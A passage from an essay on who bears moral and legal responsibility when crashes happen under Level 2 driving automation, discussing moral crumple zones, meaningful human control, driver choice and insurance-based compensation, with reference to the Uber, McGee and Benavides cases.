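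Responsibility is difficult to assign when a deer appears between 97 and 125 metres ahead, where a driver with direct control could have stopped but a supervising driver could not. The supervising driver fell short if courts compare them with a competent person steering and braking by hand, but did everything reasonable if the comparison is with a competent user of a Level 2 system. The second comparison describes the situation better. But under it, a victim may get nothing from the driver because the driver was using a system that slowed their reactions, so someone else should have to pay.

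The law can require compensation without blame. According to a lawyer in 法治日报, when a car in China hits a pedestrian or cyclist through no fault of the driver, the car's side may still have to pay up to 10% of the damage. Germany's strict liability for keepers serves a similar purpose. "Ought implies can" is therefore a strong argument against punishing or blaming a driver who could not respond, but a weak one against making the driver's insurer pay.

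### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes what happens when people ignore this distinction. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

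Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the crash of Air France Flight 447 and the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018. The car was driving itself with a human operator on board. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Investigators had found that she was looking at her phone for much of the trip, so she did have some control. Elish argues that her failure attracted attention that might otherwise have gone to the company's decisions, such as relying on one person to watch a monotonous system.

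McGee only partly fits the idea. He could easily have avoided the Tahoe, so blaming him was not a mistake. But accepting Tesla's claim that he was the sole cause would have meant ignoring Tesla's own choices.

The German simulator experiment on the sharp bend comes much closer. All 31 people using the system crossed the centre line before the warning came. If that happened on a real road, a court that blamed the driver for not steering in time would be holding them responsible for a system limit that the engineers knew about and the driver could not predict.

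The metaphor helps people notice this pattern but cannot prove that it occurred in a particular crash. We can call blame misplaced only if we know how much control each party had, which requires evidence about visibility, response times and what the driver knew.

### Tracking and tracing

Some researchers would prefer to prevent gaps in responsibility when designing the car. They use the idea of meaningful human control, which began in debates about autonomous weapons. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) starts from the principle that people can be responsible only if they have both control and knowledge. It warns that manufacturers and the law may assign drivers a responsibility that is unreasonable for psychological or physical reasons.

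The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to people's relevant reasons for acting, such as not wanting to injure anyone. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can really do and to accept the moral consequences of its behaviour (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019, *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*).

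| Case | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Ford above 65 mph, stopped car ahead | The cruise control does not respond to the driver's reason to slow down | Ford knows the rule, but the driver's manual does not mention it |
| Sharp bend | The steering follows the lane only up to its limit | Engineers know the limit, and the driver has to correct the error |
| Card Sound Road | The car detected the Tahoe but did not act | McGee accepted the job but misunderstood what the car would do |

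In all three cases, the driver, who does not understand the system's limits, is expected to answer for a crash instead of the people who do. A manufacturer could correct this by telling drivers about a limit before they reach it, or by accepting responsibility for what happens beyond it.

Better training might help a little, but Heikoop and colleagues suggest that automation shifts the demands on drivers the wrong way, from practised skills towards reasoning about unfamiliar situations. They counted what a newly qualified European driver must be able to do. From Level 0 to Level 2, the number of practised skills falls from 128 to 114, while the number of behaviours that require such reasoning rises from 65 to 81. The figures are rough, since they depend on how the researchers divided up the tasks and partly on their own inferences. But they fit the problem of a driver who no longer has to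 steer but must work out when the automated steering will fail.

The conditions also do not settle whose reasons should come first. Ford's cruise control does not respond to the driver's reason to slow for a stopped car, but it does respond to the engineers' reason to avoid braking for bridges. The tracing condition requires only one suitable person, who could be an engineer, so meeting it would not determine how a court should divide $129 million. The two conditions are more useful for designing or approving a car than for settling a claim.

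### The driver chose to switch it on

Manufacturers can reply that the driver chose to use the system and set its speed. McGee, for example, chose to use Autopilot on Card Sound Road and to press the accelerator. On this view, a driver who could not have avoided the obstacle at the last moment is still responsible for the earlier choices that led to that moment.

In the deer case, the driver's choice of speed matters more than the choice to switch on the system. If 100 km/h was too fast for a dark road through woods, the driver is at fault, as anyone driving manually at that speed would be. If the speed was reasonable, this part of the reply fails.

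Using the system changes whether the car stops in time only if the deer appears within the narrow range of distances described earlier. That range is 28 metres long with the illustrative response times and less than 10 metres long with the estimate from the take-over experiments. Even if the deer appears within that range, the driver has lawfully chosen to use a product as its manufacturer intended, probably without knowing how much it would slow their reactions.

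In a sharp bend, the choice to use the system nearly always matters, because a person steering by hand could usually have taken the same bend at the same speed. A slightly lower speed might also have kept the car in its lane. In the German experiment, the one participant who distrusted the system and steered manually showed that the failure could be avoided. So the reply applies more fully here than in the case of the deer, at least as an account of what caused the crash.

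It is less convincing as a reason for blame, because the other participants could not practically have predicted that the system would fail in that bend. A clear instruction strengthens the manufacturer's case. The plaintiffs in Benavides noted that Tesla had told drivers in its own manual not to use Autopilot on winding roads with sharp curves. A driver who ignores such a warning takes a risk they could have understood. But the manufacturer also makes a choice if its car can recognise the road and it still allows the system to be used there.

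The reply is weakest for people outside the car, such as Benavides Leon and Angulo, who had not chosen to use Autopilot or accepted its risks. McGee's choices can reduce Tesla's share of the responsibility, but they don't justify making the victims bear the loss.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin point out that thousands of drivers may use the same system at the same speed on the same road, and only one of them meets a deer. That driver took no greater risk than the others, so it seems unfair to hold only that driver responsible for the result. They suggest that all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. For example, if unavoidable crashes cost an average of €50,000 and affect one user in 10,000 each year, each user would pay €5 a year.

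Insurance would compensate victims without anyone having to pretend that the unlucky driver could have stopped. But if drivers' premiums covered all the compensation, a manufacturer would have little financial reason to make its car slow for sharp bends. Insurers would also need the right to recover money from manufacturers when a better design could have prevented the crash, and access to enough of the car's data to prove it.
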